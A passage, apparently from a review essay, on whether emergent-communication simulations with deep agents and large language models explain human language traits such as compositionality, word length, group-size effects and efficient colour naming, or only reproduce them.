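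GPT-3 poses a different problem, because its preferences come largely from human text. In 2025 Kouwenhoven and colleagues had large language models learn artificial languages and use them in signalling games. The labels began without structure and gained enough for two models to communicate. Passing the languages on made them easier to learn, but could also leave them with too few distinct words, as happened in the first of the 2008 chains. These experiments can show how language models change a language, but they can hardly show where structure first came from, since the models have already absorbed it from human text. The absorbed preferences do not always carry over to new languages, however. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which models trained on English had human-like word-order preferences in English but not when they produced a similar artificial language.

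### Does a repair explain the human trait?

In *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, Galke and Raviv argue that most mismatches between deep agents and people disappear once researchers add suitable biases. They discuss three: deep agents use long words for common things, compositional structure seems useless, and group size has no effect. They say the second was probably never a mismatch, because the problem was how researchers had measured compositionality.

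For the others, researchers already knew the human pattern and changed the agents until it appeared. Such a change may reproduce a trait for reasons that have nothing to do with people. It is more convincing as an explanation of the human trait if the added bias is one people are known to have, and if it also produces human traits it was not meant to produce.

By that standard, the impatient listener is the best of the repairs, because people do interpret sentences as they hear them. Rita and colleagues introduced it to help shorten messages, and years later it also made agents keep related words together. The length penalty is less persuasive because it rewards shortness directly, and a similar preference ruined the languages in Lian's iterated learning study.

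The repairs for group size are even weaker. In one, agents learned at different speeds, as people do, but the effect was only partial, and Galke and Raviv note that speakers had to learn much faster than listeners. But children, if anything, understand words before they can say them. Another repair tied each speaker to its own listener and also made the languages of larger groups more compositional. Since two unrelated changes produce the same effect, we cannot tell from the simulations which of them, if either, is at work in human communities.

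Colour naming shows most clearly the difference between reproducing a trait and explaining it. According to Carlsson and colleagues, Tucker and others had already obtained human-like colour systems in 2022 by training agents on an objective based on the efficiency formula. That shows that efficient agents can name colours as people do, but not how people's colour naming became efficient. Carlsson's agents had no such objective, and they learned from a predecessor and talked to a partner, as every human speaker does.

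Kirby and Smith used hand-built models to predict what a bottleneck would do before anyone tried it on people, and the 2008 chains could have proved them wrong. Few deep learning repairs have been tested this way. Galke and Raviv also observed in 2024 that researchers had tested laziness and impatience, differences in learning speed, and the tying of speakers to listeners only in separate studies, so nobody knew whether a population with all of these repairs could still learn to communicate.
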